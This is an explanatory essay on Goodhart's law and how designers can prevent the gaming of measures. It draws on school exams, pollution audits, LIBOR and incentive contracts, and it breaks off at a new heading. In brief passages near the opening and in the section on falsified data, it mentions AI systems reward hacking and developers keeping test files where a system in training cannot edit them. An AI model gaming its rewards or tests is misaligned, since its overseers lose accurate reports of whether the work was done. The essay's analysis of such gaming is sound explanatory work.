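# Goodhart's law and how to prevent the gaming of measures

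## What Goodhart's law says and the three ways to meet a target

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. Most people know it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the original observation in 1975 while discussing monetary policy. People have since applied it to school tests, crime figures, academic citations and AI training, where a system can earn a high score without doing the intended task (researchers call this reward hacking).

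The law describes a failure but not what to do about it. The options open to a school inspector or a plant manager depend on how the failure happens.

### Goodhart's remark and Campbell's earlier law

Central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation but couldn't set it directly. Many instead targeted a measure of the money supply, which they thought they might be able to manage and which had moved in step with incomes and prices. *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart's own account, says that each country, Britain included, tended to choose the measure that had shown the most stable relationship with national income until then. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock, the jump in inflation and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 could explain some of the weakening, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the authorities had targeted. Goodhart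 repeats the line "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us," which is attributed to Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada.

Goodhart summed this up at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, saying that such a pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. He later said in an interview in Radix UK's *Big data* that he is better known for it than for maybe hundreds of more serious articles.

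The remark overlaps with the Lucas critique, an argument in economics that people change their behaviour when the rules of policy change, so relationships estimated under the old rules become misleading. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of that argument and also covers the behaviour of the authorities. Authorities who have announced a target want to show that they hit it, so they may change their own behaviour or ignore manipulation they notice among the people they regulate.

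Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, had reached a similar conclusion through his work on evaluating social programmes. He presented a version of his paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974, the year before the Sydney conference. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, David Manheim (2023) thinks that Campbell probably reached it first. In the reprinted text, Campbell (2011) offers two "pessimistic laws": the more people use a figure for social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the figure, and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" that it should track.

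Campbell took his evidence seriously, though he called it mostly anecdotal. In one example, from Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote counts, even though vote counting had elaborate precautions and the census had very few. Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, but until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions, so hardly anyone had a reason to tamper with it.

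Neither man wrote the popular wording. In 1996 Keith Hoskin, writing on the history of accountability, turned Goodhart's remark into a general rule that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern adopted his rule a year later in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about the spread of audit in British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of open research, traces the famous sentence to page 308 of her article, where the topic is examination results. Her sentence is blunter than Goodhart's. He said only that a regularity will *tend* to collapse, which leaves open how far it collapses and whether anyone can slow the collapse.

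### Goal, measure and target

One of Campbell's cases shows the difference between a goal, a measure and a target, which people often confuse. In Texarkana, private contractors came into schools to give extra teaching to children who had fallen behind. The *goal* was for the children to learn more. Nobody can observe learning directly, so the organisers used the score on an achievement test as a *measure*, a number that stands in for the goal. The contractors' pay depended on how much each pupil's score rose. That made the score a *target*, a measure to which somebody has attached reward, punishment or selection.

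The contractors taught the children the answers to particular questions on the final test. When an outside evaluator found out, the contractors replied that the agreed goal was by definition a better score on that one test. Campbell thought achievement tests may well be good indicators of what pupils know, as long as teachers are teaching normally and aiming at general competence. Once the contract made the score itself the goal, a high score on the same test could mean only that pupils had been taught the answers.

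The *designer* chooses the measure and acts on it, and the *measured party* is the person, organisation or AI system whose result it records. *Gaming* means raising the measure in a way that does not serve the goal. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard the incentives, selection or training push on the measure. Campbell judged that in Chicago the pressure was high on the vote count and close to nil on the census.

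### Joiner's list and the factory quota

Much practical thinking about the problem comes from statistical process control, the study of variation in production that the statistician W. Edwards Deming and his colleagues developed from the 1950s to the 1980s. Cedric Chin, in Commoncog's *Goodhart's Law Isn't as Useful as You Might Think*, takes from that tradition a list which he prefers to the law itself. He found it in *Understanding Variation*, a book by Deming's contemporary Donald Wheeler, who credits it to Brian Joiner. Hunter, in *Distorting the System, Distorting the Data or Improving the System*, points to Joiner's own book, *Fourth Generation Management*. People under pressure to meet a target, on this list, can do one of three things:

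- improve the system, so that the work really does go better;
- distort the system, so that the number goes up and the goal gains nothing;
- falsify the data (Joiner wrote "distort"), so that the record changes and the thing it describes does not.

The standard illustration is a factory whose managers demand 10,000 units a month. If the line turns out 10,400 units in May and 9,700 in June, the foreman can keep 400 of May's units in a back room, report 10,000, and bring out 300 of them in June to report 10,000 again. Every unit he reports exists, but he has distorted the system by holding finished goods back from customers to meet the quota. His managers see two identical months, although output fell by 700.

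If the plant manager has no reserve, he can falsify the data by sending for 300 finished units from the warehouse and having his crew unpack them and run them down the conveyor belt a second time, past the automatic counter. The counter then reads 10,000, although the factory has made 9,700. Twelve such months would leave 3,600 units that exist only on paper, and the annual stock-take would show the gap. Commoncog expects the manager to lose his job at that point, but he may falsify the count anyway if he is under pressure to hit this month's number.

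The foreman can also find out why June fell short and fix the cause. This is what the managers wanted from the quota, but it is his slowest option. Wheeler says people rarely take it because comparing a count with a quota reveals nothing about how the line works. A line that averages exactly 10,000 units, with ordinary ups and downs, will miss the quota in about half of all months even if nobody does anything wrong. A foreman who has to explain each miss, and who has neither the time nor the knowledge to change the average, is left with the other two options, which are both easier.

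Campbell's examples fall under the same headings. American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solve. Some officers falsified the data by leaving citizens' complaints unrecorded, or by recording them only after solving the crime. The pressure also distorted criminal justice itself, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a long list of unsolved burglaries, some of which he probably had not committed. Soviet nail factories distorted production without falsifying any figures. They made the largest nails when planners set output by weight, and the smallest when planners counted items. Campbell had two laws because he saw two kinds of damage, to the number and to the work, which closely match the two bad options on Joiner's list.

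Commoncog draws a remedy from each option. The designer can make the data harder to falsify, for example by having somebody outside the factory count the stock. The designer can also make the system harder to distort, in the factory's case by checking what leaves for customers as well as what passes the counter. Finally, the designer can give people enough slack, and enough knowledge of what drives the result, to improve the system. Chin's example is Amazon's weekly review of its figures. He insists on this last remedy because blocking the two bad options doesn't make anyone able to improve the system. A foreman who can't stockpile or falsify the count will still miss the quota if he can't make the line run better.

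These remedies leave the quota unchanged, while others change the measure or how the designer uses it. The designer can let the people affected by the measure help choose it, keep it secret, randomize part of it, or attach smaller rewards or penalties to it. Managers need these remedies less than governments do because they can go to the production line and see what is happening. Chin warns that his principles suit companies and probably won't work for broad social policy.

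### Four ways for a measure to come apart from its goal

Joiner's list assumes that somebody is under pressure and reacts to it, but a measure can also fail when nobody reacts. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, proposed four separate mechanisms, and Manheim helped him write them up (MIRI, *New paper*, 2018). Their short taxonomy is *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

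**Regressional** Goodhart occurs because almost every measure is the goal plus some error. Selecting the highest scores therefore favors both merit and lucky errors, and the winners turn out worse than their scores suggested. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Height goes with skill, but the tallest people available are not the best players. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four effects because it affects every inexact measure.

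A simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose a hospital's score M is its true quality G plus an error E, both measured from their averages, and that G and E are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The best estimate of the hospital's true quality is then its score multiplied by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)), which here is one half. A hospital that scores 3 above average is expected to be only 1.5 above average in quality. If the error variance were three times the quality variance, the estimate would drop to 0.75. The ranking is still useful because the top scorer has the highest expected quality. But in the equal-variance case, if the hospital that scored 3 is measured again next year with a new, independent error, its expected score is 1.5, which will look like a decline even though nothing in the hospital has changed.

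By the same arithmetic, the lowest scorers should rise towards the average on a second test, and somebody can exploit this. A pupil who scores 3 below average should score about 1.5 below the second time, even with no teaching in between. Campbell had heard rumours of remedial programmes that admitted only the lowest scorers on the first test, and so could report gains they had done nothing to produce.

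A designer who knows how large the errors are can correct for them by marking scores down, as the factor of one half does. This correction depends heavily on the bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error under other assumptions. With normal errors, choosing high scores does very little harm. But if the errors follow a power law, so that they are occasionally huge, and their tail is thicker than the goal's, then among the top scores a higher score means a worse expected result, because an enormous score is much more likely to come from an enormous error than from enormous merit. Choosing the highest scorer would then be a mistake, and no fixed discount would correct it.

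**Extremal.** The relationship between measure and goal may hold over the ordinary range and fail outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for, which changes the relationship between recorded wind speed and storm damage when the damage is greatest. Height also becomes a less reliable guide to basketball ability at the extreme, because very tall people tend to be less well coordinated than moderately tall ones. Data from the ordinary range give little warning of this failure, and *Embedded Agency* considers it harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the change can be sudden.

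In the **causal** form, the designer acts on the measure, or on something connected with it, and the action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A doctor who gives a feverish patient a drug that only lowers temperature gets a better thermometer reading but does not treat the infection. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a planner who chooses sites for windmills using wind-speed records that are accurate and that he understands correctly, but then builds so many windmills that they slow the wind and the records no longer apply.

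**Adversarial.** Another party with its own aims reacts to the designer's measure. In the stock example, a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras for the reward. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this as a supposed event, and it may be only a story. They distinguish such cases, where the designer's incentive creates the motive, from cases where the other party already had its own reasons to influence the designer's choice. The other party can exploit any of the mechanisms above, as the remedial programmes did with regression to the mean.

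Of the four kinds, only the adversarial one involves gaming. Nobody cheated in the hospital, wind or thermometer examples, so a designer who finds that high scores have stopped bringing good results can't assume that someone is cheating. An audit can stop a foreman from recounting old stock, but it can't remove the luck from a hospital's score or make a straight line hold beyond the data it was fitted to. Joiner's remedies against distortion and falsified data deal with the adversarial kind. The other three require better statistics or less optimisation pressure.

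### Manheim's catalogue of strategies

Five years after the taxonomy, Manheim turned from how measures fail to what a designer can do about it. His article is a perspective piece that surveys strategies through reasoning and examples but does not test them against each other. He weighs them by the qualities a designer wants in a measure: low cost and available data, speed, simplicity, fairness, the trust of the people involved, and resistance to corruption. He argues that these qualities conflict, so a designer has to give up some of one to get more of another.

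| Strategy | What the designer does | What it tends to cost |
|---|---|---|
| Diversification | Adds measures for parts of the goal that the first one leaves out | Simplicity; each new measure needs its own protection |
| Aggregation | Combines several measures into one score | Simplicity and motivation; the designer also finds gaming harder to foresee |
| Secrecy | Hides the details of the measure | Trust and a sense of fairness; the secret leaks with repeated use |
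| Choice after the fact | Picks or weights the measures once the work is finished | Speed of feedback; opens a door to favouritism |
| Randomisation | Lets chance set some of the weights or rewards | Fairness; reward follows the goal less closely |
| Human judgement | Asks peers or experts to rate what numbers miss | Working time; invites flattery and infighting |
| Limited maximisation | Sets a standard to reach in place of a number to push up | Ambition, since effort may stop at the standard |
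| No measure, or no reward | Drops the measure, or keeps it only as feedback | Control over that part of the work |

Diversification, or adding more measures, helps with some kinds of gaming but not others. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, the school has a reason to neglect science, art and physical education. Even a rough measure of time spent on art would reduce that incentive. But if pupils are cheating in the arithmetic test, adding a science test gives them another chance to cheat and takes up lesson time.

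Manheim recommends an exercise he calls pre-gaming, in which the designer imagines how people would game a measure and changes the rules accordingly before adopting it. He also warns that rules that close every loophole can end up dictating how people do the work. For example, a school that pays teachers for hours in the classroom discourages them from preparing lessons. If the school then prescribes the hours of preparation too, it takes away the teachers' judgement about what their pupils need.

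Which drawbacks are acceptable depends on who is designing the measure. Manheim thinks public authorities have a greater duty to be fair and resist corruption, while private firms more often need quick results. A sales manager might be able to wait until December and choose the weights after seeing the year's figures. An education ministry that did the same to its schools would have to explain its choice of weights to the schools that lost out.

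## Making the data hard to falsify

The plant manager who ran old stock past the counter was able to because his own crew decided what went on the belt. The simplest defence is to put the data under the control of someone who gains nothing from the result. At Amazon, the finance team checks other departments' figures, and AI developers keep test files where the system in training can't edit them. When people with a stake in the number have to supply it themselves, the designer can penalise false entries, for instance by checking a random sample and paying less for inaccurate work.

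Both approaches protect only the record. In Texarkana, where the contractors taught pupils the answers, an outside marker would have recorded the same scores.

### Outside scoring: the Regents exams

Pupils in New York State take the Regents exams to finish high school. In the 2000s they had to pass five core subjects (English, mathematics, science, US history and global history), each scored from 0 to 100. Pupils who scored at least 65 in each earned the ordinary Regents diploma. For older cohorts, 55 was enough for a lower "local" diploma, which the state was phasing out. Teachers at the pupil's own school marked the papers, including essays and other open questions that required judgement to mark.

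*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) examined 1.6 million of these exams taken by New York City pupils between 2004 and 2010. The number of pupils at each score should form a smooth curve, because only the markers see the chart that converts points into a final score, so pupils can't aim for exactly 65. Instead, there was a dip just below each pass mark and a cluster of scores at or just above it. Pupils taking the history exam were 14 times as likely to get a 65 as a 64, according to *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* (Andrews, 2016).

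Economists call this pattern bunching, and its size gives an estimate of how many scores markers changed. Dee and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores well away from the pass marks, then extended it to estimate what unbiased markers would have reported near them. Suppose the curve predicts 500 papers between 60 and 64 but schools report only 300, while the pass mark of 65 has 200 more papers than predicted. Markers would then have raised about 200 papers to a pass. The shortfall and the surplus usually differ slightly by chance, so the researchers averaged the two. They estimated that markers had inflated about 6 percent of all core exams, and 43.9 percent of those in the narrow range around a pass mark.

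Honest re-marking is unlikely to explain the surplus of maths and science scores at the pass mark. State rules required schools to mark these papers a second time if they first scored between 60 and 64, which would correct some genuine mistakes. But if the re-marking were honest, it would lower some scores and raise others well past 65, whereas nearly all of the surplus was at exactly 65. The city's tests for younger pupils also had important cutoffs, but the state marked them centrally, and their scores showed no jump at the cutoffs.

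Bunching shows how many papers were altered but not which ones, so it can justify a reform but can't support a charge against a particular teacher. It also depends on a threshold, so it won't reveal a marker who adds three points to every paper.

Dee and colleagues found little sign that schools inflated scores because officials judged them on the results. Markers inflated about 60 percent of the scores near the cutoffs in 2001 and 2002, before the federal or city system for holding schools to account took effect, and about 42 percent in 2008–2010, when both were running. A randomised experiment in the city offered some schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that included Regents results. Those schools inflated 41 percent of such scores, compared with 44 percent in the other schools. The researchers think most markers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly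 failing. If they are right, attaching smaller rewards to schools' results would have done little to reduce the inflation.

The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the practice in February 2011. In May the state's Board of Regents told schools to stop re-marking papers that had just missed the pass mark. In October it banned teachers from marking their own students' state exams, starting in January 2013. New York City went further and had teachers from other schools mark the exams at central sites. About half of its high schools tried this in June 2012, a year before the rest, which allowed a comparison between the two groups. The table gives Dee and colleagues' estimates of how many scores near 65 were inflated.

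| Exam session | Marking arrangement | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | Own school marks, and re-marks near misses | 73% | 62% |
| June 2011 | Own school marks, no re-marking | 17% | 13% |
| June 2012 | Pilot schools' papers go to outside markers | 0.4% | 12% |
| June 2013 | All papers go to outside markers | about zero | about zero |

Most of the improvement came with the cheaper reform, an instruction to mark each question only once. Some of it may reflect the newspaper story, since markers now knew that people were looking at the scores. Outside marking removed the remaining manipulation. Nobody tried outside marking while schools were still re-marking near misses, so its effect on its own is unknown.

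Moving the marking out of teachers' own schools was also the expensive part. In the 2012 pilot, most schools sent teachers to a central site to mark on paper (Chalkbeat, *Teachers give new Regents exam scoring system mixed reviews*, 2012). The following year the city hired the testing company CTB/McGraw-Hill to scan essays and send them to teachers at computer terminals. The system broke down in June 2013, and scores in several subjects were late just as schools were preparing their graduation ceremonies. One teacher wrote to Chalkbeat that after 14 years of teaching English she had been told to spend two days marking geometry. The city cancelled the $9.7 million contract that September, after confusion for tens of thousands of students (Chalkbeat, *After two companies botch test scoring, city to recoup money*, 2013). Most of these problems came from bad software, but teachers who mark at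 their own schools don't need scanners, travel or a contractor.

It is harder to judge whether honest scoring helped the pupils. Dee and colleagues compared pupils who scored near the pass mark with pupils who scored safely above it, before and after the reforms. They estimate that an inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points. They also estimate that it lowered the chance of taking the courses for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points, but this estimate is imprecise (standard error 5.1 points).

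Retakes explain how inflating scores could help some pupils graduate but keep others out of advanced courses. Of every 100 pupils who failed because nobody raised their score, about 50 retook the exam, passed, and graduated with an ordinary diploma. About 23 would not have graduated even with an inflated score. About 17 lost a diploma that an inflated score would have given them. The remaining 10 studied the subject again, passed, and went on to advanced courses, mostly in mathematics, that they would otherwise have skipped. An inflated score would have hidden a gap in their algebra. Across the city, score inflation had let about 1,000 more pupils graduate each year.

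So the reform removed discretion that had sometimes done good. A marker may know, for instance, that a capable pupil was ill on the day, which the exam paper doesn't show. But teachers used this discretion unevenly. Among pupils who scored just below the pass mark, they were less likely to help those with poor behaviour records and those who were Black or Hispanic. The share of near misses who got help also varied by school, from about 24 percent at the stricter end to 56 percent at the more lenient end. A state that wants to be lenient towards near misses can lower the pass mark or allow appeals, which makes the leniency open to everyone and visible in the data.

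### Auditors who depend on the plants they audit

New York could use markers from other schools, who had little reason to care whether a stranger's pupil passed. Regulators often rely on hired outsiders instead, and the inspected party often hires them. Company audits and credit ratings commonly work this way. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat did too. In 1996 the High Court there ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from a private audit firm.

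The Gujarat scheme had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although taking the required samples and having a laboratory analyse them would have cost about 40,000 rupees for a typical textile plant. Many auditors evidently reported readings they had never taken.

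With the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- They paid every auditor the same 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
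- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings. These *backchecks* were unannounced, and typically came about ten days after the audit, at the same spot in the plant and for the same pollutants.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, which they scored by the average gap between an auditor's readings and the backchecks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

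Near the end of the experiment, they also backchecked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, so they could compare the reports with real pollution. The legal limit for airborne particles from a boiler stack was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system placed 73 percent of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit, but the backchecks found only 19 percent there. Auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, while the backchecks found 59 percent.

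As in New York, the bunching alone did not prove fraud. A factory trying to spend as little as possible on filters might aim for just under the limit, and honest readings would then bunch there too. The second set of measurements ruled this out because it showed no such bunching in real emissions. It also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write "just compliant" than to measure and document a very low reading, so the false reports misdescribed some clean plants as well as many that exceeded the limit.

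Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this to roughly 5 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so it is unlikely that the reform merely attracted more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors put 39 percent of particle readings in the band just below the limit, where backchecks found 14 percent.

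Better data also led the factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Almost all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimate, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

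This is because accurate data improved behaviour only where the regulator was willing to act on it. When its own inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 percent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 percent. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report and carried on as before.

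The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors who receive a higher fee but face no checks can keep the extra money without doing the work. Backchecks are less effective if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still attracts clients. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too small to pay for the samples.

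Increasing government inspections had less effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the same team's report to their funder, describes a parallel trial in which retired officials increased the number of visits from about two a year to about four. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution.

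Independent auditing costs money, though in Gujarat it probably repaid it. Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300, and they call both figures tentative. Two years is also a short test. Backcheckers who visit the same factories for a decade could start taking bribes too, and then somebody would have to check them. (Automatic monitors take the visiting engineer out of the process, but people can interfere with those as well.)

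India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. Its August 2025 environment audit rules provide for assigning auditors at random, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. But industries can still hire auditors to check their own compliance, and experts consulted for Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) said the scheme's integrity would depend on the auditors' independence. At the end of December 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still choosing an agency to run the scheme.

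### Replacing banks' estimates with actual loans

A backcheck needs something to measure a second time, and for decades LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, had nothing of the kind. LIBOR was meant to be the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from one another without collateral. Lenders used it to set the interest on trillions of dollars of loans, usually as LIBOR plus a fixed margin. As Duffie and Stein (2015) explain in *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks*, a group of banks each gave a daily estimate of the rate at which it could borrow, and LIBOR was calculated from these estimates rather than from actual loans.

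The banks that supplied the estimates used to set LIBOR also held contracts whose value depended on it. Investors treated a high LIBOR as a sign of trouble in the banking system, so a bank that admitted to high borrowing costs risked looking weak. A bank can easily distort an estimate, and an outsider can hardly prove it false, because it describes a loan that may never have taken place. News reports in 2008 revealed widespread manipulation.

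The natural remedy was to calculate the rate from real loans. A trader who wants to move such a rate has to lend or borrow real money at a bad price, which is impractical in a large market. Suppose a benchmark is the average rate on $1 billion of overnight loans, and a trader lends $100 million of that at half a percentage point below the market. His loans are a tenth of the total, so the benchmark falls by 0.05 points. He gives up about $1,400 in interest for the night, which a trader with large contracts tied to the rate might gladly accept. In a market of $1 trillion, the same fall would take $100 billion of underpriced loans and cost about $1.4 million a night, and very few traders have $100 billion to lend.

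Transactions are therefore harder to fake than statements, but people can still manipulate them. In *Robust Benchmark Design* (2014), Darrell Duffie and Piotr Dworczak analyse how to construct a benchmark when the people who generate the data profit from the result and can either misreport or trade at distorted prices. A trade at a distorted price is still a real trade, so an accurate record will include it. In Joiner's terms, a trader who does this is distorting the system rather than falsifying the data.

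Regulators couldn't rebuild LIBOR from transactions because banks had largely stopped making the short, unsecured loans it was supposed to describe. A rate based on those loans would have depended on a handful of trades. Duffie and Stein recommended using a wider set of bank borrowing, and moving many derivatives to rates that included no bank risk. In 2017 Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, called for markets to stop using LIBOR before 2022. Money and Banking's *Eclipsing LIBOR* predicted that this change would be very difficult. US dollar LIBOR ended on 30 June 2023. American banks now mostly use SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which is calculated from actual overnight loans backed by US government bonds.

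SOFR is much harder to manipulate than LIBOR, but it measures a different quantity. Loans secured by government bonds carry almost no risk for the lender, so SOFR leaves out the part of LIBOR that reflected doubts about banks. This is an improvement for traders who only want to bet on the general level of interest rates, but it can be a problem for banks that lend to companies, because the two rates tend to move apart in a crisis. Central banks cut rates and SOFR falls, while frightened investors charge banks more for unsecured loans.

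The effect is largest on credit lines, which let a company borrow up to an agreed limit at any time, at a reference rate plus a fixed margin. Suppose the margin is two percentage points and, in a crisis, the risk-free rate is 1 percent but banks must pay 4 percent for unsecured funds. A company with a LIBOR line would pay about 6 percent, while one with a SOFR line would pay about 3 percent. The company with the SOFR line would have a strong incentive to draw the full amount, and the bank might have to borrow at 4 percent to lend at 3. At the end of 2019, the 20 largest American bank groups had about $1.3 trillion in undrawn credit lines to companies.

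In *Bank Funding Risk, Reference Rates, and Credit Supply*, Cooperman, Duffie and colleagues (2023) used a model calibrated to bank data to estimate how banks would respond to the switch from LIBOR to SOFR. In a repeat of the 2008 crisis, companies would draw about 60 percent more on SOFR lines than on LIBOR lines. A typical large bank that foresees this would charge more from the start, raising the expected cost of drawn credit by about 0.15 percentage points, and would offer about 6 percent less in credit lines. These estimates depend heavily on where the borrowed money goes. When companies drew on their lines at the start of the COVID pandemic, they left about 94 cents of every dollar on deposit at the same group of banks, which then had little need for expensive funds. If banks expect that to happen again, the switch to SOFR could even increase the supply of credit lines.

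In the same model, the best reference rate for a typical large bank would have about 72 percent of LIBOR's sensitivity to bank risk. The industry has tried to create new rates that restore some of this sensitivity. This requires measuring what banks pay to borrow without collateral, and there are still few such loans at short maturities.

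## Making the measured system hard to distort

A trader who lends real money at a bad price to move a benchmark leaves an accurate record of a real loan. Much gaming outside finance also involves real actions that are accurately recorded. H.J. Heinz once paid its division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, describes how the managers delivered steady growth by shifting the dates of shipments and paying for services before the company received them. An auditor could have confirmed every shipment and payment. An official who washes the streets around an air monitor also gets a correct reading of unusually clean air.

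Better records can't stop this kind of gaming, so the designer has to make distorting the work less rewarding than improving it. Which is more rewarding depends on what changes the measure and how the reward is set.

### When pay covers only part of the job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks, some easy to measure and some not. Earlier economic models gave the worker a single task whose output the employer could see, so a stronger reward brought more of what the employer wanted, and its main drawback was that it exposed the worker to bad luck. One of the paper's examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Standardised tests capture basic skills fairly well, but they miss curiosity, creative thinking and much of what pupils can do in speech and writing. A teacher with limited time and attention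 will work harder under such a scheme, but will also move effort from the untested skills to the tested ones.

The best reward for one task therefore depends on how well the employer can measure the other tasks that compete for the worker's attention. If nobody can measure an important task, a fixed wage may be the best contract, even when the employer can measure everything else very well. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought this helped explain why firms use bonuses so much less than the older theory predicted.

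They also analysed remedies based on job design. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one person, with a strong bonus, and the rest to another person on a salary. If one teacher drills basic skills and a colleague teaches higher-level thinking at another time of day, the first teacher's bonus can't reduce the effort that goes into the second teacher's lessons. Employers can also restrict activities that compete with the work. A salesman on commission needs few rules about personal business in office hours, because every hour away from customers costs him money. A salaried official doesn't lose pay this way, so the employer has more reason to set rules.

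Splitting a job works only if its tasks can be separated. Sears used to pay its car-repair mechanics according to the profit on the repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, and California officials prepared to close the repair business across the state. The tasks of finding real faults and inventing them could not be separated, because a mechanic could do either while inspecting the same car.

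### How strongly to reward a flawed measure

The economist George Baker built a model of this problem, and Gibbons sets out a simple version. If we apply it to a repair shop, a mechanic can put effort into two activities, fixing real faults and talking customers into repairs they don't need. The measure is the total on customers' bills. Each activity has a value to the owner, written f, and an effect on the measure, written g.

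Suppose a unit of effort on real faults is worth 1 and adds 1 to the bills. A unit of effort on persuasion is worth nothing but adds 2, because customers who know little about cars are easy to persuade. So f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 2). The burden on the mechanic from each activity is half the square of the effort put into it, so each extra unit is more tiring than the one before. The owner pays a bonus of b for each unit on the bills.

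The mechanic adds effort to an activity until the next bit costs as much as it earns. With these costs, that happens when effort equals b times the activity's g, which is b for real faults and 2b for persuasion. The net gain to owner and mechanic together is the value of the real repairs minus the cost of all the effort:

b − ½(b² + 4b²) = b − 2.5b²

The gain is largest, at 0.1, when b is 0.2. If the owner could see effort directly and pay only for real repairs, the mechanic would put in 1 unit of effort, worth 1 and costing 0.5, for a gain of 0.5. The best bonus on this measure achieves a fifth of that. Any bonus above 0.4 leaves the two of them worse off than no bonus.

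Suppose the owner makes persuasion harder, perhaps by having mechanics show customers the worn part before replacing it. If a unit of persuasion then adds only 0.5 to the bills, g becomes (1, 0.5), the best bonus rises to 0.8, and the gain rises to 0.4.

| Effect on the measure, g | Bonus, b | Effort on real faults | Effort on gaming | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1.5 |
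| (1, 2) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (1, 0), no gaming possible | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The mechanic puts 0.4 units of effort into gaming both before and after the reform. The reform helps because it lets the owner offer a much stronger bonus, which quadruples the effort on real faults. An owner who judged the reform only by the amount of gaming left would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

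For any f and g, the best bonus is f·g/|g|², where f·g is the sum of the products of matching entries and |g|² is the sum of the squares of g's entries. This bonus achieves a share of the possible gain equal to the squared cosine of the angle between f and g, drawn as arrows. If the arrows point the same way, the measure rewards activities in proportion to their value and the share is 100 percent. The angle is about 63 degrees in the first version of the repair shop, which gives 20 percent, and about 27 degrees in the second, which gives 80 percent. The lengths of the arrows affect the size of the bonus but not the share. If the owner counts bills in cents instead of dollars, the best bonus is a hundredth as large and achieves the same share.

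The example makes the favorable assumption that needless repairs are worthless but do no harm. If each unit of persuasion instead did 0.5 of harm, through lost customers or lawsuits, f would be (1, −0.5), f·g would be 1 − 1 = 0, and the best bonus would be zero. Sears did abolish its commission plan in 1992.

In Baker's model, a measure can also distort effort even if it correlates closely with the goal, which is what people tend to look for. The correlation may come from events that nobody in the firm controls. A division's earnings and its company's share price both rise in a boom and fall in a recession, but a manager paid on earnings can still neglect long-term investment, which the share price reflects and this year's earnings don't. A later version of the model, in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002), describes a measure by how far it distorts effort and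 how much risk it puts on the person whose pay depends on it.

### Telling gaming from improvement

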